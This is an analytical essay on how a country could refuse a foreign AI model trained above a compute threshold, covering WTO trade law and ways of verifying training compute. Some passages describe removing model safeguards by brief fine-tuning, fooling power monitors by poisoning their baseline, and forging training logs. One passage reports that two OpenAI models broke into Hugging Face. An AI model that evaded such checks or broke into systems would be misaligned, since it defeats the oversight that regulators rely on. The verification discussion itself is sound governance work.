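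If D rents machines in A to train M, the run takes place in A, so inspectors can halt it under the domestic limit even though D's engineers are in B. If D trains M in B and a cloud company in A later hosts the weights, the run is already over, so A can act only against the hosting.

A cloud company from A might also own the data centre in B where D wants to train. A can regulate its own companies abroad, so it could forbid them to supply computers for any run above 10^27 FLOP, wherever the machines are. Unlike a refusal of entry, this could stop the run before the weights exist. D would have to find a cloud provider from another country.

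US export controls were designed mainly for chips that cross a border, but a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent access to one over the internet. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites cloud computing and smuggling as ways around the controls. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government require licences for certain foreign customers to use chips remotely. The bill then went to the Senate. Even if enacted, it would not decide whether an American cloud company may host a model trained abroad.

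### Weights that anyone can download

If D publishes M's weights, A can order a download site with an office in A to remove them. By then, users may have copied the weights to sites in a dozen other countries. Gomes doubts that any single country can contain open weights. By 2025 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing.

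M's size would slow this down. Suppose M has 2 trillion weights and uses all of them on each token. Compressed to 4 bits each, or half a byte, they would take up

2 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 10^12 bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 13 of them to hold the file. The full file is even larger if M uses only some of its weights on each token, as many large models do. Most people in A could use M only through a company with a lot of hardware, and A can regulate that company if it operates there. But a small model distilled from M might run on a laptop, where A would be unlikely to find it.

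Publication also makes it easier to disguise a model. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Such changes would defeat a condition based on what M refuses to do, but A could still exclude every altered copy because of how D trained M. However, someone could rename a copy and upload it as a new model, and A would have to work out where it came from.

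D also has less to lose if it gives M away, because free downloads bring in no revenue for A to take away. D might still earn money by hosting M or advising companies that use it.

Gomes objects more broadly that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent said that their organization suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those employees were breaking company rules, not a law with penalties, but A should still expect some secret use of M. Secret use is a serious problem if A mainly fears what people could do with M, but it matters less if A wants to discourage the next training run in B, because an employee who secretly uses a free copy pays D nothing.

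### Hosts, business users and public buyers

Cloud companies are the easiest to regulate, because they have buildings and bank accounts in A. But A cannot reasonably expect them to investigate every file their customers upload. Under British copyright law, importers are liable only for articles they know, or have reason to believe, are infringing copies. A could adopt the same standard and publish a list of refused models. A host would then be liable if it knowingly ran M, but not if a customer had deceived it with a renamed copy. The British rule also exempts imports for private and domestic use. A could do the same, since the burden of searching people's laptops would far outweigh the benefit.

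Large businesses would also find it hard to hide their use of M, because they sign contracts, keep accounts and employ people who may report them. A could require companies above a certain size to record which models they use, and could fine those that use M commercially. If D had listed its shares on an exchange in A, A could also demand information directly from D.

A business could respond by moving the work abroad. A bank in A might ask a contractor in B to analyse its loans with M and send back a report. The bank would have neither the weights nor an account with D. A could forbid the bank to buy the service, but that would be close to the case of the drug, and A would have to decide whether the bank had bought access to M or only a report written with M's help.

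The government can apply a stricter rule to its own purchases. A ministry can refuse to pay for M without regulating D. It can require suppliers to promise that neither their products nor their work under the contract involves M, and reclaim its money if the promise is false. The contract can bind a supplier in B that has agreed to it, and it can cover a report or software as easily as an API. Trade agreements may limit this freedom, as they may limit the rest of A's condition.

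## Whether world trade law permits a ban based on training

Suppose A and B both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Only governments can bring cases there, so D cannot, but B could complain that A broke its trade commitments by refusing M. A panel, usually of three trade specialists, would ask which commitments cover M, whether A's ban discriminates, and whether an exception excuses it. The commitments mostly don't cover what A's ministries buy for their own use, unless A has also signed the WTO's separate agreement on public purchasing.

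### Whether M is a good or a service

The main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Its members may not ban imports, favour one member's goods over another's, or treat imports worse than like domestic goods. These duties apply to all goods.

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a member must generally treat services from all other members alike. But its duties to open its market and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own apply only in the sectors it has listed in a schedule of commitments. It can also limit a commitment to certain ways of supplying the service, such as through a local branch.

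When D sells API access to M, it supplies a service across the border. If D ships the weights on a hard drive, the drive is a good. WTO members have never settled how to classify a downloaded file, so B would probably complain under both the goods and the services agreements.

Most governments wrote their services schedules in the 1990s, long before anyone sold access to a large AI model. Many of these schedules list data processing, and B could argue that M's service falls in that category. A might reply that M's customers are buying a different service, such as legal advice, which A never agreed to open to foreign suppliers.

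B's best precedent is *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009). China had promised to let foreign companies help distribute "sound recordings". The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels until 2019, held that the promise covered music sent over the internet, because the meaning of such general terms can change over time. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) cite the case in an appendix on trade law in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call it debatable whether trade law applies to AI, but assume that it does.

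If A has made no relevant GATS commitment, it can stop API sales of M as long as it applies the same rule to every WTO member. If A has made one, GATS forbids it from imposing quotas in the sector the commitment covers. B would then cite *US – Gambling* (2005), in which the Appellate Body treated a ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero. A could answer that its rule sets a standard for how developers make models and does not limit how many of them may sell. No WTO panel has had to decide whether a rule about AI training is a quota or a standard.

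### Two models with the same weights

Developers H and J each train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, below A's limit. They use the same software, starting numbers and documents, in the same order, and produce identical files that a customer could not tell apart. H selected the documents with simple software, while J first trained a much larger model, with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, to select them. A admits H's model but refuses J's because the larger training run contributed to J's product.

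Trade law restricts discrimination between "like" products. Panels usually judge likeness by comparing the products' physical properties, uses, tariff classification and appeal to consumers' tastes. The WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), a panel report on Malaysia's complaint about EU biofuel rules, treats biodiesel from palm, soybean and rapeseed oil as like products, although palm biodiesel clogs fuel filters sooner in cold weather. H's and J's models are far more alike than these fuels. Only consumers' tastes could distinguish them, if customers in A refused to buy a model made the way J's was, but A would have little need for a law if most customers refused.

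A government may still treat some like products differently, as long as imports as a group do not end up worse off than domestic products and no member's products end up worse off than another's. A's rule would probably fail this test. A halts training runs that would produce a banned model, so every model trained there since the limit took effect complies with the rule, while some models from B do not.

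B would not have to prove that A intended this. The EU's criteria for high-risk biofuels named no country, but palm oil was the only crop that met them. The WTO panel found that the EU had treated Malaysian biodiesel less favourably than like products from the EU and third countries.

A could therefore lawfully distinguish between H and J, but it would have to justify the distinction under an exception. It could not claim that J's model was more dangerous to customers than H's, so its whole defence would have to rest on the large training run that J carried out first.

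### The general exceptions

GATT Article XX lists aims that can excuse a breach, including protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, and conserving exhaustible natural resources. GATS Article XIV has a similar list for services. It omits natural resources and adds public order, which a government can invoke only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

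A would rely mainly on human life. It could argue that a model from a very large run might help someone make a biological weapon, or might get out of its developer's control during training. Under both agreements, a ban on these grounds must be "necessary". Trager and colleagues set out four parts of the test:

- how important the aim is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how much the measure restricts trade
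- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Few aims are more important than preventing mass deaths, so A would have a strong argument on the first point. A ban on M restricts trade about as much as any measure could, so the case would depend on the other two points.

Since the ban comes too late to make D's run safer, A would have to show that refusing M makes the next such run less likely. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the Appellate Body accepted that a measure's contribution to its goal may take time to appear. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones, and mosquitoes that carry disease breed in discarded tyres. The Appellate Body did not require Brazil to estimate how many lives the ban would save. But Brazil could argue fairly simply that fewer imports would lead to less waste, whereas A would have to predict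 how developers plan their runs.

B would then propose alternatives, such as testing M before it goes on sale or limiting what it can do. Whether these would work depends on A's stated aim. If A wants to protect customers from what M can do, testing is less restrictive and more accurate than a ban. A would also struggle to explain why it admits E's model, which is just as capable. If A wants to prevent dangerous runs, no test of the finished model achieves that, but A has to defend the weaker argument about contribution. A could plead both aims, but B would then attack the weakest part of each.

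If A passes the necessity test, it must still satisfy the article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. The clause forbids a government from applying its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade.

### From tuna to palm oil

Most of the leading cases on production abroad concern fishing, hunting or farming. The leading case on a ban on an online service is *US – Gambling*.

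| Case | What the importing government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Tuna–Dolphin* (1991, 1994) | The US banned tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins | The US lost both cases |
| *Shrimp–Turtle* (1998) | The US banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for turtles | The US lost because of how it applied the ban |
| *Shrimp–Turtle* (2001) | The US accepted other methods that protected turtles as well | The US won |
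| *US – Gambling* (2005) | The US banned remote gambling | The US lost over betting on horse races |
| *EC – Seal Products* (2014) | The EU banned most seal products but exempted those from Inuit hunts | The EU lost over the exemption |
| *EU – Palm Oil* (2024, 2025) | The EU set out to stop counting most palm biodiesel towards its renewable energy targets | The EU's aim survived, but it lost over administration |

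Early panels doubted that a country could use trade to regulate production elsewhere. Vidigal and Donoghue (2025), in *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality*, trace this view to a dispute over a Belgian levy. Belgium charged the levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, unless the exporting country had a system of family allowances like Belgium's. A 1952 panel found this hard to reconcile with the spirit of the GATT.

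The *Tuna–Dolphin* panels reasoned similarly. The 1994 panel acknowledged that the GATT allows some rules about conduct abroad, since Article XX lets a country refuse goods made by prisoners. But it objected that the United States was trying to force other governments to change their policies. If every importer could do that, the panel said, countries could no longer count on the market access they had negotiated. GATT members did not adopt either report, so neither became binding.

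In *Shrimp–Turtle*, the Appellate Body held that a measure does not fall outside Article XX merely because it makes access depend on whether exporting countries follow a policy the importer has chosen. It declined to decide whether the article has a territorial limit, finding that the turtles' migration through American waters gave the United States a "sufficient nexus", or link, with them.

The United States lost anyway under the chapeau. It had refused even shrimp caught with the right nets if they came from a country it had not certified. It had also negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the Asian countries that complained. Afterwards it began to accept comparably effective programmes and offered to negotiate with those countries too. Malaysia challenged the ban again in 2001, before the talks had produced an agreement, and lost because the Appellate Body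 held that the United States only had to negotiate in good faith.

A's safest course is to offer B negotiations before the ban takes effect and to judge D's training run on its own facts. If A refused every model from B, it would repeat the mistake from the shrimp case, because it would exclude F's model even though it would have allowed F's training run at home.

In *US – Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept its online casinos out. The Appellate Body accepted that a ban could be necessary to protect public morals and public order, given concerns such as fraud and gambling by children. But another American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States had not shown that its ban applied equally to those companies, so the ban failed under the chapeau. An exemption for even one favoured domestic laboratory could weaken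 A's case in the same way.

*Seal Products* extended the moral argument to production abroad. The EU banned most seal products because its citizens objected to cruel hunting, including in Canada and Norway, and the Appellate Body accepted this as a matter of public morals. A could make its complicity argument on the same ground, even if an accident abroad would never reach its citizens, but it would need evidence that they object to paying for such training runs. The EU lost the case over its exemption for Inuit hunts, which in practice mainly helped Greenland, because the EU had done much less to help Inuit hunters in Canada qualify.

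The palm oil cases are the most useful to A, because the harm was uncertain and mostly indirect. The EU feared that demand for biofuel crops would push other farming into forests and wetlands, mainly abroad, and so release greenhouse gases. The WTO panel found a sufficient nexus because climate change is global. It also read the EU as regulating European demand for fuel rather than emissions abroad. Vidigal and Donoghue report that in the parallel case Indonesia invoked its sovereign right to regulate its own territory, and the panel replied that Indonesia remained free to do so.

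A could use both arguments. A pandemic or a worldwide cyberattack would spread beyond B, and A is regulating its own demand for models. The comparison is imperfect because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming in A, whereas D's training run may never hurt anyone. However, the panel required only a reasonable basis in the scientific evidence and held that governments may act on risks they cannot yet quantify. A would still need evidence that risk rises with compute and a reason for setting the threshold at 10^27 FLOP.

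The EU lost on how it ran its system, because it had not reviewed its deforestation data in time and its criteria for certifying low-risk palm oil were too vague. A compute limit would go out of date faster than forest data. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a limit A chose in 2026 might catch fairly harmless models by 2029. A should review the limit on a fixed schedule and publish its reasons.

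One panelist went further in a separate opinion, finding it partly arbitrary to single out palm oil when soybean oil appeared to pose the same risk, and concluding that the EU's measure was also a disguised restriction on trade. B would make the same argument about E's model, which A admits even though it can do everything M can.

### Russia's challenge to the carbon charge

The next major ruling on production abroad may concern CBAM, the EU's carbon charge on imports. Russia asked the EU for consultations in May 2025, and the EU refused because of the war in Ukraine. The EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026, but members cannot block a second one (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026). On 25 September, the WTO agreed to set up the panel (Ziegler, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*, 2026).

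Russia's complaint covers, among other things, the method for calculating emissions, the default values and the verification requirements, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*. Russia also argues that free emission allowances amount to an export subsidy. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026) reports that the EU is confident its system complies with WTO rules and will take part but deal only with the panel, not directly with Russia.

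The claims about default values and verification are directly relevant to A's rule. If the panel finds that the EU asks too much of foreign steel mills, B will argue that A asks too much of D. A's position would be harder to defend than the EU's, because a mill without records can still sell its steel in the EU by paying the charge.

The panel might never decide that question. The EU argues that Russia cannot rely on WTO rules to gain better access to the European market while it wages the war. If the panel decided the case on that ground, the question would remain open for the many other countries interested in it. Third World Network reports that developing countries strongly opposed both CBAM and the EU's deforestation rules in a WTO committee.

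### The security exception

A might prefer to avoid the chapeau by invoking the security exception in GATT Article XXI and a matching article in GATS, which allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The exception has no clause about discrimination, so A could ban models from B alone. But it applies only in listed circumstances, which include trade in nuclear materials, certain military supplies, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

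For decades some governments argued that only the country invoking the security exception could judge whether it applied. A WTO panel first ruled on this in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail through its territory to countries such as Kazakhstan. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency broadly enough to include armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis between states, and general instability in or around a state, but held that political or economic differences alone were not enough.

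Once an emergency exists, a government has much more freedom. It can largely define its own security interests, provided it acts in good faith, and its measure must be at least plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 clearly met the definition of an emergency.

Catastrophic AI risk fits this text poorly because a grave danger is not the same as an emergency in relations between states. A and B might be close allies who disagree about how risky D's run was. Many people would call a possible loss of control over AI a matter of essential security, and a panel might well agree, but that would not establish such an emergency. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' argument that a worldwide glut of metal justified its steel and aluminium tariffs, because the glut was not comparable in gravity to a war. The United States did not accept that panels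 could review its judgement.

A would have a much better case in an actual crisis. If a model trained in B had broken into hospital computer systems in A, and B's government refused to help stop it, a ban on models from B would respond to a dispute between the two states over an attack. A permanent rule that applied equally to developers in friendly countries would be harder to present as an emergency measure.

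The exception also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace and security. If the Security Council ordered states to refuse models from training runs above a certain size, A could comply without proving an emergency. An ordinary treaty would not have this effect, though it could help A defend its ban under the general exceptions.

### How confident A should be

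Trager and colleagues propose an international organization that would certify countries' AI regulation. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. In the appendix, they find that such controls are compatible with trade law at first sight and would likely pass the necessity test if they reduce the risks from AI.

The paper is right that the exceptions can cover production methods. It calls this arguable, but *Shrimp–Turtle* and *Palm Oil* make the case stronger than that. The paper is also right that international standards would help, because an importing country would then be applying a rule that many governments had agreed on. A cannot rely on that argument, because it chose the 10^27 FLOP threshold on its own.

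A ban is most likely to fail under the chapeau. The appendix mentions the chapeau's wording but focuses mostly on necessity. In *Shrimp–Turtle* (1998), *Gambling*, *Seal Products* and *Palm Oil*, the importing government established a legitimate aim but lost because it had applied its measure unfairly. A ban on AI from uncertified countries is especially vulnerable because it would exclude even careful developers in those countries, just as the ban in *Shrimp–Turtle* excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when the fishermen had used the right nets.

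Trager and colleagues also rely on the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which lets countries set mandatory requirements for safety and national security. That agreement covers goods, so it would not protect a ban on API access. They stress that the security exception lets a state take action "which it considers necessary", but since the *Traffic in Transit* ruling, a panel would first ask whether there was an emergency.

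Their conclusion could still be right, but the outcome depends on details that the drafters of a ban can control. The most important is probably how A treats its own developers.

### Whether A has halted its own runs

In the version of the rule used so far, A halts every training run on its territory that exceeds the limit. Suppose A's inspectors have shut down a run by K, a domestic developer, and K has lost the money it spent. When B complains, A can show that it imposed the same limit on its own industry and accepted the loss.

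Now suppose that country A has no domestic limit. Developer K trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP in A and sells it there, while A refuses D's model M because D's training run in B was just as large. B would easily prove that A treats imports worse than domestic models. Under the general exceptions, A would then have to explain why it objects to a run of that size in B but allows one at home.

A's best answer would be that its inspectors can supervise K's run but not D's. This difference is real and might justify asking D for more proof, but it would not justify refusing M regardless of how well D had guarded its run. The United States made a similar argument in *US – Gasoline* (1996). It let domestic refiners set pollution baselines from their own past data but held foreign refiners to a fixed standard, arguing that foreign data were hard to verify. The Appellate Body found this unjustifiable,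 partly because the United States had not tried hard enough to arrange verification with the governments concerned.

Real laws will probably fall between the two versions. A might halt commercial runs but exempt a national laboratory, or leave enforcement to a minister who never orders a halt. If the laboratory's models stay inside the government, B can't complain of competing sales, though it can still question whether A believes such runs are intolerable. If the laboratory licenses its models to companies in A, the exemption resembles the American one for horse racing. Similarly, if a cut-off date lets K keep selling a model from an old run above the limit, D must be able to sell one of the same age.

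An actual halt would strengthen A's evidence but not guarantee a win. A's demand for data-centre logs might still be unreasonable, and K's competitors in A would still gain from M's absence. B might also argue that A adopted the limit because its own developers had fallen behind. But without a domestic limit, A would probably lose under the general exceptions, however serious the danger.

### Rulings without an Appellate Body

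The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A panel report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt a report that is under appeal. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

Governments of all kinds appeal WTO panel reports. In early 2026 the United States appealed a report on its clean-energy tax credits, in a case China had brought (SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). The EU often defends the WTO's rules, but it appealed a ruling on its duties on Indonesian biodiesel in September 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025)) and a ruling on steel two months later (Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen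 fries case* (2025)).

A and B could agree in advance to avoid this. The EU, China and other members have joined an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals. USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China* describes how the EU and China adopted the arrangement's procedures in July 2025 for their dispute over electric cars. If A had joined, B could obtain a binding ruling. The United States has not joined, so if A were the United States, it could appeal and leave B without an enforceable ruling.

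Even after a binding ruling, the losing side can take a long time to change its rules. The European Commission promised to adjust the EU's biofuel rules after Malaysia's case (*WTO rules on renewable energy dispute* (2024)), and neither side appealed the report in Indonesia's case, according to Indonesia at Melbourne. The Commission adopted amendments in April 2026, but the European Parliament objected to them in July, so they could not take effect in September as planned (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)). Before Parliament objected, Indonesia had asked for permission to retaliate, and the EU had sent that request to arbitration (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026)).

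A WTO dispute can take longer than an AI model stays commercially useful. In the palm oil cases, Malaysia waited more than three years for its panel report and Indonesia about five. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be more than a hundred times larger after three years, and hardly anyone would still want M. WTO rulings generally require a government to change its measure in future and do not compensate companies for lost sales, so even if B won the case, D would have earned nothing from M in A.

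A ruling could still matter for later models. If B won, it could use the report to press A to change the rule, and other governments would cite the report when designing their own rules. Even the unadopted *Tuna–Dolphin* reports influenced the debate for years. A panel could also depart from the approach of *Shrimp–Turtle*, since there is no Appellate Body to correct it. Vidigal and Donoghue ask whether that approach can survive the opposition to the EU's environmental rules.

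They also describe a newer way for exporting countries to respond. The 2024 text of the trade agreement between the EU and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, contains a "rebalancing mechanism" for measures that substantially reduce the agreed benefits of trade, even if those measures are lawful. If A and B had such an agreement, A might have to compensate B for excluding M, even if A won every argument about the exceptions.

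## Proving how a foreign model was trained

A cannot find out how D trained M by testing M, whereas a customs officer who doubts the label on a plank can have a laboratory identify the species of tree. H's and J's models had identical weights, although only J had carried out a training run above A's limit, so A could not have worked out which one to refuse by testing the two files. Most of A's evidence has to come from D's records, D's staff or the machines used for training.

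A needs to know how much compute went into M, when and where D trained it, and which earlier models D built on. The compute total determines whether M is over the limit, the date determines whether a cut-off protects it, and A can use the location to find records. D's safeguards would matter only if A exempted careful runs, because any run above 10^27 FLOP currently fails regardless of safeguards.

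### Estimating M's compute

The standard estimate, 6 × weights × tokens, gives 3 × 10^27 FLOP for M. The factor is 6 because processing one token takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in the annex to its guidelines and lets providers use any method that is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin makes no difference to M, whose true figure would be at least 2.1 × 10^27. But a developer that reported 8 × 10^26 might have used 1.04 × 10^27. If A allowed the same margin, it would have to examine more closely any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^26.

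Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on some or all of them. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from this later training alone. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model.

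Suppose D had pre-trained M on only 60 trillion tokens. D then has M generate 100 trillion tokens of attempts, discards most of them and trains M on the best 10 trillion. Generating a token takes only the first two operations per weight.

| Version of M | Calculation | FLOP | Above A's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's actual run | 6 × 2 trillion × 250 trillion | 3 × 10^27 | Yes |
| An outsider's low guess | 6 × 1 trillion × 100 trillion | 6 × 10^26 | No |
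| An outsider's high guess | 6 × 3 trillion × 300 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | Yes |
| Shorter pre-training only | 6 × 2 trillion × 60 trillion | 7.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Shorter pre-training, plus training on the best attempts | 6 × 2 trillion × 70 trillion | 8.4 × 10^26 | No |
| The same, plus writing all the attempts | 8.4 × 10^26 + 2 × 2 trillion × 100 trillion | 1.24 × 10^27 | Yes |

D does the same work in the last two rows, so A has to specify in its statute whether discarded attempts count. A should follow the European Commission, which counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards.

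A can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. The last figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. If A knew only that D had used 700,000 H100s for four months, the pre-training range would give about 1.1 to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. D's chips achieved 40 percent, so the whole range is too low, but A would still correctly refuse M. For a run half as long, the range would be roughly 5.5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and A could not decide from chip records alone.

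### Audits and insiders

An auditor can compare D's declared figure with records kept for other reasons. If D rented its computers, the cloud company has billing records and logs of which chips it assigned to D. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such records to add up each customer's compute, but warns that a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would probably have to share information. If D owns its data centre, there may be no outside company with records to compare.

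*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. An auditor in B can often confirm that the jobs in D's logs took place, but showing that D left nothing out is much harder. At 40 percent of full speed, D's site needs only 41 days to reach A's limit, so a six-week gap in the logs could hide a barred training run.

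*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data-centre operators register all their workloads, then show that enough of their chip time went to something other than a large training run. A high total of chip time would not by itself be enough for D to satisfy A, or for A to condemn D. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending at the AI companies it studied, so D may have used much of its chip time for ordinary experiments.

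Employees can reveal facts missing from the logs, such as a second data centre or a safety test that managers cancelled. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A can offer informants protection and money, but D's staff in B may break B's law by talking, and their silence proves nothing.

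### Power, location and attestation

Electricity meters can show that a data centre is under heavy load, and infrared images can reveal one that D did not declare, but neither can distinguish training from a climate simulation. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured one chip much more closely. He clamped a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. Software then flagged any current that differed from those recordings. It detected at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in one of five ways. Detectors in two earlier studies had learned from examples of training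 and were 97 to 98 percent accurate. However, one of them detected only 43 percent of training disguised in a way that was not among its examples.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if all 700,000 chips at D's site had that rate, A would get about 80,000 false alarms an hour. A could ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a run like D's needs many thousands of chips at once. Sabotage is harder to deal with. If D secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the chip's permitted work, the software can learn to treat training as normal. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, and the monitor then completely missed a disguised run and raised no alarms on permitted work.

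D admits that it trained M. The dispute is about how much compute D used, and even a perfect probe would not give A that total. Probes would be more useful on the chips that D says were serving customers, where they could reveal a training run missing from D's logs.

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign a report on the software it is running, and an auditor checks the signature. Nvidia's H100 can do this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the secure mode did not yet work across many chips, as a large training run requires. H100s also have counters for the operations they perform. Nvidia designed these for debugging, so they offer little protection against a developer who wants to alter them. Chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and it would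 take another four years for enough data centres to install them.

A chip's location would be easier to prove. Trusted servers can send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The replies would show A that D's chips were in B, but not what the chips had computed.

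*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that auditors could replay declared work elsewhere and compare the results. The paper acknowledges that recording at the edge of the network directly prevents only the removal of hidden work's results, not the work itself. If D trained M and served customers from the same building, the weights would never have to leave.

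D would have to install almost all of this equipment before the run. A therefore has to publish its technical requirements well before it starts refusing models, or honest developers won't be able to meet them.

### Re-running part of the training

D could instead save copies of the half-trained model throughout the run and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy as it went along. An auditor could later take one copy, repeat the next stretch of training on the same data and see whether the result came close to the next copy. If D had invented a share *s* of the stretches, checking *k* of them at random would expose at least one with a probability of about

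1 − (1 − s)^k.

If D had invented a tenth of the log and the auditor checked 30 stretches, the chance of catching D would be 96 percent.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on networks with at most 500,000 weights. The system rejected no more than 4.4 percent of honest runs. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison. Checking M this way would take at least 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so A would have to allow its auditors a larger run than the one it objects to.

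The spot-checks alone would take a manageable amount of compute. If D's log divided the run into 10,000 equal stretches, repeating 30 of them would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 26 days on 10,000 H100s. But the formula applies only if D invents a large part of the log, and D could cheat by inventing much less. It could log a modest training run in which, at one point, the weights suddenly jump to those of a model it had trained in secret. Thirty random checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including that stretch, so the auditor should always check the stretches in which the weights change most. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers produced false logs that passed such checks, using less compute than honest training would take.

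A zero-knowledge proof would let D prove that it had done a calculation correctly without showing anyone the data or the weights. An auditor can check such a proof quickly, but producing one is extremely slow. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) took 16.8 seconds to prove one training step on 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one machine would need about 65,000 years to prove M's training on 250 trillion tokens. The true time would be even longer, because the system adjusts only a small set of added weights, which reduces the work about tenfold.

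In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by proving how a finished model performs on data the auditor chooses. They estimate that proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds. Such a proof could help A enforce a capability limit, but it doesn't cover how the model was trained.

More efficient proofs would not fully solve A's problem either. They could show that D carried out the run in its log, but they could not rule out other runs.

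### Testing whether one model comes from another

Tests on the models themselves are more useful for tracing ancestry. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that can detect when a company has downloaded a model, trained it a little further and sold it under a new name. The test involves giving the suspect model and its possible parent the same random text to continue, then checking whether their outputs match more often than the suspect's outputs match those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive identifications were correct. It works through an API, but the paper does not try it on a model that a company has deliberately disguised.

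A can learn more if it has both models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a method that compares the weights and internal activity of two models and can identify which parts of one come from the other. For example, it showed how Meta had cut down its Llama 3.1 8B model to make Llama 3.2 3B. The method still works if someone retrains individual layers from scratch.

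Distillation is harder to detect, because the new model need not share any of its teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which candidate teacher's writing it has become better at predicting. The method almost always picks the true teacher from a list that includes it. Determining whether the list includes the teacher at all is much harder. Accuracy was 60.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when the teacher was unlike those used to set up the test. When the method had only the final answers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and not its reasoning, it never identified R1 as the teacher.

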